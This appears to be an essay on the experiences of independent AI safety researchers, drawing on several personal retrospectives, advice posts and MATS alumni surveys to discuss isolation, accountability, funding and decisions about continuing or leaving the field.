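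Even with an office, Bussmann had to decide for himself when he had done enough work to take a day off or go on holiday. He says you might feel guilty when you do, and mentions the worry of wasting donors' money. An employee with 25 days' leave doesn't have to justify each day off in this way. A solo researcher could set their hours and holidays at the start of a grant, ideally in the application, so that the funder has agreed to them.

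After the first month he knew he wanted to continue and applied for another grant. He didn't get it, which left him without an income. He signed up with a food delivery service to pay the rent while he waited for other responses, and planned to enter a competition with prize money. A fallback like this makes a rejection less frightening, though it won't improve the research.

### People who like working alone

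Despite all this, Bussmann called independent research "fantastic" and encouraged others to try it for two months. He could work on whatever seemed most interesting or important, which many academics only get to do after tenure or retirement. He also had enough slack to help other people with their projects.

Altair thought his temperament suited solitary work especially well. He had far more ideas than time to investigate them, and he didn't much care about status or whether other people could make sense of what he was doing. He felt "kinda 'meh'" about arranging regular research conversations, though he said this might be a huge mistake.

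His later choices suggest that working alone that year was at least partly a mistake, since he then arranged several meetings a week and concluded that he was a reasonably good fit for leading researchers. But he may have needed the year alone to find an agenda that other people could join. A researcher can also be happy alone and still get too little criticism. Those who don't mind what others think may be at particular risk, because they won't miss it.

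### A deadline nobody enforced

James Lucassen had a much worse time. When his contract with MIRI ended in September, he wanted to find out whether MIRI was right that other people's alignment research had no real chance of working. He planned to read, think and talk to people. He knew this could go on indefinitely, so he set a firm date at the end of the month to stop and re-evaluate.

When the deadline came, he still didn't know what to do next. He decided he needed only a little more thinking and didn't set another. Over the next two months, he mapped out disagreements and wrote dialogues with himself, but he gradually stopped getting work done. He began to dread sitting down at his desk, and he stopped wanting to talk to people because he was embarrassed about how little he had done.

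So he withdrew from people just when he most needed someone to tell him to stop. A bad month can isolate even a researcher who started out with plenty of friends and colleagues.

His review date had two weaknesses. Nobody else was expecting a decision from him, and he hadn't said what he would do if he was still confused by then. Jay Bailey's rule for leaving the field at least named the events that would trigger it. Lucassen later concluded that when you investigate someone else's view, you must be able to give up after a reasonable effort. Otherwise you either accept the view or keep investigating it forever.

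He got out by applying for almost anything that would teach him practical skills. In January he flew to London for ARENA, a course in machine-learning engineering, where he happily worked ten-hour days. His half-finished ideas improved as he explained them to other participants and to people at LISA, the AI safety office where he was working. A researcher at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation based there, then spent a weekend helping him build a first version of an experiment, and he finally had a workable project.

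Lucassen credits both the company and the relief of no longer having to settle the whole question at once. The two effects are hard to separate. Someone who went to the same office still trying to resolve every disagreement in the field might have benefited less.

He continued the project through SPAR, a programme that matches mentors with people who want research experience. He was now mentoring a team of four, and he quickly found that managing research is hard. At first he wanted the team to finish one experiment before starting the next, and his mentees didn't have enough to do. He also avoided thinking about questions that might have forced him to throw work away. In the next round he gave each mentee a separate line of work from the start, and he thought he managed them significantly better.

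### Remedies, roughly in order of effort

A **shared office** is the easiest remedy for someone who lives near one, but many people don't. It provides company and quick answers to small questions. One commenter on Altair's review worked better beside other people but had moved from the San Francisco Bay Area to Grass Valley, a small town where company was harder to find. Officemates who work on something else also may not be able to help with a paper's central argument.

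A collaborator can catch serious mistakes. In *My AGI safety research*, Steven Byrnes recounts that a colleague caught a critical mistake in an early draft of two posts on social drives, and that he then rethought and rewrote the whole thing. Collaborators needn't put in equal time. Gretta Duleba, who is studying John Wentworth's research full-time, gets about a week of material from a few hours of his explanations.

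But partnerships take time to find and can end badly or expensively. Coordinal's founder split from one co-founder in October 2025 and another in January 2026, and had to sort out legal agreements both times. The founder also thought they had shown the work to too few people. A friend finally tried the platform in February 2026 and couldn't work out the interface, a problem the founder could discover with one demonstration and no partner.

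Byrnes also shows nearly all his complete drafts to language models. In December 2025 he found their advice usually bad, though they usefully caught some problems. Models have improved a great deal since then, so their criticism is probably better now than he suggests, particularly for finding mistakes in proofs or code.

A fixed review date is much harder to keep than to set. After Lucassen's experience, it seems sensible to also write down a default decision, such as "if I still can't choose by the 30th, I apply for the course". The researcher can send it to somebody who will ask about it on the 30th. Byrnes has an "accountability buddy" who could do this. The buddy needn't understand the research, so one is easier to find than a collaborator, but this also means that a researcher can meet every deadline on a project that isn't worth doing.

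**Promising to publish** gives other people a chance to judge the work. Hobbhahn (2022), in *Some advice on independent research*, recommends committing from the start to publish a post, even if nothing works. Dovetail asks for a write-up after ten weeks, although it doesn't expect results by then. A promise to a funder is harder to forget because the funder may send a reminder, as Manifund did to Abram Demski for his *Understanding Trust project update*. But writing takes time away from research, as Altair admits about his fellows' explanatory posts. Bussmann found that writing up took much longer than he had expected. Readers also may not respond.

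A structured programme can provide feedback, company and accountability together. Pivotal (2026) ran a nine-week fellowship at LISA in London that summer, with about 25 peers, weekly mentor meetings and weekly support from a research manager. For people who can't move to London, AE Studio's *AIAF Fellowship 2026* (2026) offered eight weeks of remote work from September, with a $12,000 stipend and a research manager working with each team every day. Every team worked towards a LessWrong post.

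Programmes take away some of the freedom that Bussmann valued. AE Studio's alignment team sets the research direction, so its fellows aren't independent researchers in Wentworth's sense while they are there. Lucassen liked SPAR a lot, but he had committed to a three-month plan and felt he had to include every mentee's work in the final write-up. He thinks he might have done slightly better research if he had felt freer to change course, but that the programme is probably right to ask for the commitment. Programmes are also short. Pivotal can extend funding, mentorship and workspace by up to six months, but only for strong projects.

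## Deciding whether to continue, join an organisation or leave

When a grant runs out, an independent researcher can apply for another, look for a job or leave the field. Marius Hobbhahn wrote about when working alone makes sense after about a year of doing it alongside his PhD. Hobbhahn starts with an argument that almost nobody should:

1. Good independent research takes an agenda of your own, basic research skills, self-discipline and some way of catching your own mistakes.
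2. Institutions often want to hire people who have all of these.
3. People who lack them will probably do slow or poor research, since nobody is there to teach them, unless they are especially talented or find a mentor.

If all of this is true, the people who would be good at independent research can get jobs, and everyone else should learn from somebody first. Hobbhahn calls this reasoning naive and lists five situations in which working independently is reasonable:

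- The work is a side project or a bridge between jobs, usually for someone who already has research training.
- No institution is pursuing the person's agenda, but a funder finds it convincing. John Wentworth is his main example.
- The person doesn't want a full-time job.
- There are too few jobs for the good candidates.
- The person wants to live in a particular place or have complete freedom.

One commenter had worked independently because they didn't want to move to another city and because hardly any organisation that might have hired them took remote workers.

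Most of the exceptions explain why a capable person might not have a job. They don't help someone whose skills are weak, and Hobbhahn often recommends upskilling to people in that position. When people ask him about independent research, he often finds during the conversation that they would rather understand and replicate existing work than produce something new.

### Whether an institution would hire them

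In late 2025 the mentoring programme MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in AI safety. Even organisations with money to hire had too few senior people to supervise juniors, so they took only candidates who needed very little supervision. This ought to favour good independent researchers, who have been working without supervision.

An employer also has to know that the researcher is good. The interviewees preferred to have worked with a candidate themselves, or to have a strong endorsement from a colleague they trusted. They found this far more informative than credentials, interviews or even publications. After a year alone, a researcher may have plenty of posts but nobody who can vouch for how they work. Technical organisations also mostly wanted people who could run experiments quickly on an existing agenda, which is a poor match for someone with an unusual agenda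 of their own.

Most of the technical organisations expected people who start new lines of research to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more routine experiments. However, MATS had not formally checked how accurate its similar 2024 report was, so this forecast is a weak basis for planning a career.

Some capable people go unhired, so a researcher who may want a job later should spend part of the year working with someone employers already trust.

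### How a project shrinks

Hobbhahn also describes how he thinks an independent project typically goes. Someone has a plausible idea and gets a grant. They make some progress, hit obstacles that are worse than they looked, and reduce the scope. The smaller project is still too ambitious, so they pick one sub-question. They are making progress on it when the grant nears its end, so they publish the unfinished work and receive some kind comments. They feel dissatisfied and move on to other things.

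His guess is plausible. Each cut is sensible when the researcher makes it, but after several they may be working on a question they would never have applied for funding to study. A supervisor would often tell them to stop. Hobbhahn suggests that researchers without one ask how likely it is that exploring further would change their final decision. He often realises early that a project wouldn't be worth it even if it succeeded, and drops it.

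### Jay Bailey finds a job

Jay Bailey had worked as a software engineer for three and a half years and had almost no experience of machine learning when he applied to the LTFF for a study grant. He writes in *Reflections on my 5-month alignment upskilling grant* that he spent days agonising over how much to ask for, then gave the fund three figures, equal to 50%, 75% and 100% of his pay as a contractor. It chose 75%. He planned 25 hours of deep work a week and managed about 20 hours of work in total. He felt guilty about the hours but was happy with what he had learned.

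His application had set aside time for a subfield he would choose later. This let him switch from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, to transformers, the type of neural network behind language models. He thinks he probably wouldn't have got into MATS if he hadn't been able to switch.

The following year was much messier. In *Reflections on my first year of AI safety research*, Bailey says he had treated getting into MATS as the goal and applied to any mentor who seemed likely to take him. Two accepted him. He turned down one of them, Beth Barnes, who worked on evaluations (tests for dangerous abilities in AI models), because he doubted that governments or AI companies would act on the results. He didn't know that her team was already evaluating GPT-4. At MATS he spent a lot of time on mathematics, his weak point, and got little research done.

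He then moved into mechanistic interpretability. He applied to MATS again and began a two-week trial project with a partner, who did most of the work. They stopped working together after a week, and Bailey gave up a couple of days later. He eventually concluded that he wasn't suited to interpretability research, but he had already accepted a six-month grant to do it. Unlike his first grant, this one tied him to a subfield.

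He spent it working with Joseph Bloom, who later released the interpretability library that Manifund lists among its successes. Bailey struggled to put in the hours because he didn't know how to start the tasks, and he was reluctant to ask Bloom for more information because he thought a smarter person wouldn't need it. At the time, he assumed he had a general productivity problem. Things improved when Bloom began giving him postponed engineering jobs.

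Bailey explains the improvement with comparative advantage, an idea from economics. Suppose Bloom can do five times as much research in an hour as Bailey, and twice as much engineering. If Bailey spends an hour on research, the project gains one unit of research. If he spends it on engineering that Bloom would otherwise have done, he saves Bloom half an hour, in which Bloom can produce 2.5 units. So the project gains more from Bailey's engineering, even though Bloom is better at both kinds of work.

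With these illustrative numbers, the arrangement breaks even when Bloom spends 18 minutes explaining each hour of Bailey's work. Bloom then saves only 12 minutes, which is worth the one unit Bailey could have produced alone. If the explanations take any longer, Bailey should go back to research. Bailey kept them short by taking on many small tasks. He also saves Bloom time only if Bloom would eventually have done the tasks himself.

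An engineer working alone can't save a partner's time, so the example is a good argument for someone with Bailey's skills to join a team, which he soon did. By the end of 2023 AI companies had promised to test their models for dangerous behaviour, and the UK government had committed £100 million to a taskforce on AI safety. Companies and the government were now interested in evaluations, so Bailey applied for jobs in that area. He reached the late stages of the hiring process at Apollo Research, which Hobbhahn now runs, and then accepted an offer from the taskforce.

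Bailey did little research of his own that year, which supports Hobbhahn's worry about people who start without the necessary skills. But his year also fits the exception for people between jobs. The grants gave him time to learn what he was bad at and to meet people, and MATS led him to Bloom. This outcome would satisfy a funder who wanted to help someone start a career in AI safety, but not one who wanted interpretability findings from Bailey himself.

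### Judging a job offer

Bailey later left the UK institute that grew out of the taskforce, and his MATS profile lists him at Arcadia Impact, a British nonprofit. *Jay Bailey's Shortform* describes how pay affected his interest in a possible job at Google DeepMind. He promised himself and several people close to him that if he joined the safety team of a leading AI company, he would donate everything it paid him above what a less lucrative job would have paid. Almost immediately, before he had an offer, he became much less interested in the job.

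Bailey already had enough money and lived well below his means, and he had not noticed the salary influencing him. One commenter suggested instead that the thought of making very large donations is itself unpleasant. If so, the experiment exaggerates how much the salary mattered. Anyone comparing a grant with a better-paid job can still easily try a version of it by imagining that both pay the same. Bailey thought he would very likely join Australia's new AI safety institute once he had security clearance.

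### A rule for quitting

During his first year of research, Bailey had a loose rule that he would leave the field if he couldn't get a job in it and failed to get funded twice.

The rule is good because he could tell when it applied, and one rejection would not have ended his career. But it depends entirely on what employers and funders think of him. A researcher who keeps getting small grants could go on for years without producing anything useful, and the rule would never apply. Someone with little money might also run out before the second rejection.

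The two rejections may not be independent either. When the Long-Term Future Fund closed in 2026, it sent Lightcone Commons almost all the applications it had permission to share, and some of its managers took part in that platform's first round. If both rejected an applicant, the same person may have judged that applicant twice. Anyone who adopts Bailey's rule now should count only rejections from people who judged separately, and should add a date by which they want a result of their own.

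### Richard Möhn leaves

Richard Möhn had met both of Bailey's conditions when he left in March 2020. The LTFF and the EA Foundation Fund had rejected him, and he knew of no alignment organisation that would hire him to work remotely. He wanted to stay in Kagoshima for family reasons.

The timeline in *I'm leaving AI alignment* shows that little of the four years was paid research. Möhn started in April 2016 as a research student. He experimented with ways to interrupt AI systems that learn from rewards, and spent a lot of time applying for jobs and internships. In 2017 he supported himself with part-time work and began programming a planning algorithm to persuade one organisation to hire him. In 2018 Ought, an alignment organisation, rejected his application, but he worked on improvements to its software anyway.

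He was funded for nine months between January 2019 and January 2020, less than a fifth of the whole attempt. In that last stretch he defined 23 possible projects, picked one and studied the basics of machine learning for the third time. AI Safety Camp then accepted him and chose his proposal for one of its teams, but he couldn't find the money to take part from March to May.

Möhn kept changing his mind about what had gone wrong. Two weeks after the original post, he added that his biggest strategic mistake was probably to aim for results and jobs from the start, instead of spending 2016 to 2018 learning the basics. That December he wrote that doing projects was perhaps fine after all, but that he should have kept to one area so that each built on the last. He suspected that he should have worked on programming languages, which already interested him, instead of machine learning, which seemed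 most relevant to alignment. In May 2021 he added that staying in one area would also have helped him keep up his relationships with the researchers in it.

All of these are plausible, but they would have led to quite different years. Someone who read only the first correction would take a long course in machine learning, while someone who also read the second might never open the textbook.

One commenter on the post thought Möhn's mistake was applying only to alignment organisations. The commenter suspected that, for most people, working for a year or two as a machine-learning engineer at an ordinary company and then moving to a safety team would have much the same impact as joining the safety team straight from university. Möhn agreed, and couldn't remember why he had dismissed the idea. He had thought about doing this after he left, but because of the pandemic and his worries about income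 he took a software job as soon as he could.

I think this advice comes too late for Möhn, but it is better than any of his own revisions for someone in his position, because an ordinary job would have paid him while he learned. It may be harder to follow now. The people MATS interviewed valued experienced engineers more than ever for their ability to spot bad AI-written code, but expected to need fewer juniors to carry out technical work within two to five years.

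Möhn soon returned, and by October 2020 he was coordinating applications for the next AI Safety Camp. His LessWrong profile, which appears beside *I'm leaving AI alignment*, now refers readers to Ashgro's entries in a 2025 funding round for examples of projects "we're sponsoring". He now seems to support other people's research indirectly.

### How far to trust these accounts

Both men knew how things had turned out when they wrote. Möhn had decided to leave, and Bailey had a job. Bailey wanted to show people that they could make a lot of mistakes and still be all right, and a commenter thanked him for countering survivorship bias, the distortion from hearing only about successes. But Bailey had succeeded too, and someone who made the same mistakes without getting the job would have a less encouraging story and less reason to publish it.

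Chance also affects which reviews people see. James Lucassen, who left independent work for a job, cross-posted his *Retrospective* to LessWrong about three months late, after remembering that three people had told him they liked it.

Sempere (2021), in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, gives some idea of how many people say nothing. Sempere searched for public traces of 23 grants, at least two years after the fund made them:

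| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Less successful than hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Unsuccessful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Eleven of the 23 grants (48%) did at least as well as expected. If the six grants Sempere could find out least about had all gone well too, the figure would be 74%. Those six received the largest share of the money, 36%.

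Sempere at first counted projects with no visible output as failures, but on following up found that some of these people had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find. The searches were brief, and the sample also included projects other than research, such as a community space in Moscow. Sempere kept the grant-by-grant assessments private, partly because a bad public review could hurt someone who had taken a reasonable risk. As a result, even an outside evaluator left most of the individual failures unpublished.

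Hindsight is a problem in the published accounts. Bailey handles it fairly well by asking what he could have known at the time. He still endorses the reasoning behind his move to interpretability, though the move went badly. He doesn't endorse choosing a mentor without talking to both candidates, because he could have asked Barnes whether anyone took evaluations seriously. Möhn mostly judges his decisions by their results, so it is hard to tell which were bad when he made them.

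The authors also know that funders and possible employers may read their posts. A commenter on the LTFF's closing announcement was sure that, in such a small field, many grants would go to grantmakers' friends and former colleagues. A known referee also counts for a lot in hiring, so criticising a former mentor in public is risky. Bailey defends his mentor and praises his collaborators every time he mentions a difficulty with them, and Möhn stresses that everyone treated him well. They may be sincere, but a researcher with a grievance would have good reason to write the same things.

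None of these researchers can compare their year of independent work with what they would have done otherwise. Möhn doesn't know whether he would have returned to alignment in 2020 if he had taken an engineering job, or whether he would have liked the salary and stayed in the job. A funder could get closer to an answer by tracking what happens to the applicants it narrowly rejects as well as those it narrowly accepts.

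### What happened to MATS alumni

MATS asks its former participants what they are doing, including those who would never write a retrospective. Its most relevant follow-up covers an extension from April to July 2024, in which people continued their research with less supervision. MATS accepted 36 of 50 applicants. Applicants needed their mentor's endorsement, a good research plan and their own funding, so those accepted started, as a group, in a much stronger position than Möhn.

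About five months afterwards, 18 of the 36 answered questions about their work. Six were doing independent research, four were doing PhDs and three were unemployed. MATS gives the share working at safety organisations as 6% (one person) in one place and about 17% (three people) in another.

So few people answered that the unemployment figure of 17% could be badly wrong. The rate for the whole group could be anywhere from 8%, if everyone who didn't reply had work, to 58%, if none of them did. Neither extreme is likely, but people embarrassed about having no job may well be less willing to answer.

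Even so, the results suggest that institutions do not hire everyone who can do good research. About three-quarters of the group published something. Almost all of those who described their plans at the end of the extension hoped to join an existing safety organisation, but MATS found no clear case of someone who had planned to join a leading AI company and did so. Several people were between positions or doing independent research while they looked for a permanent job, so the six independent researchers may not have chosen independent work over employment.

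In an earlier, larger survey in the first half of 2024, MATS heard from 72 people, 46% of the alumni of its first four programmes. Of the respondents, 49% were working or interning on alignment and 29% were doing independent research. One had been applying for suitable jobs for years and now found short-term grants too stressful. Another made a comparison that most retrospectives leave out, and thought they might have improved more as an engineer if they had stayed in their old job.

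The newer figures look better but are less useful for this question. In the third quarter of 2025, MATS received 123 responses to a voluntary alumni survey, which successful people were more likely to answer. Only four respondents came from the spring 2024 extension. The table in the analysis puts 90% or more of most cohorts at AI safety organisations, but the summary gives 50–80% or more, so it is unclear which is right. When recruiting for its summer 2026 programme, MATS said about 80% of alumni worked directly in AI safety or security. Neither source separates independent researchers from employees, so the 29–33% from 2024 is still the best available estimate of how many alumni go on to work alone.
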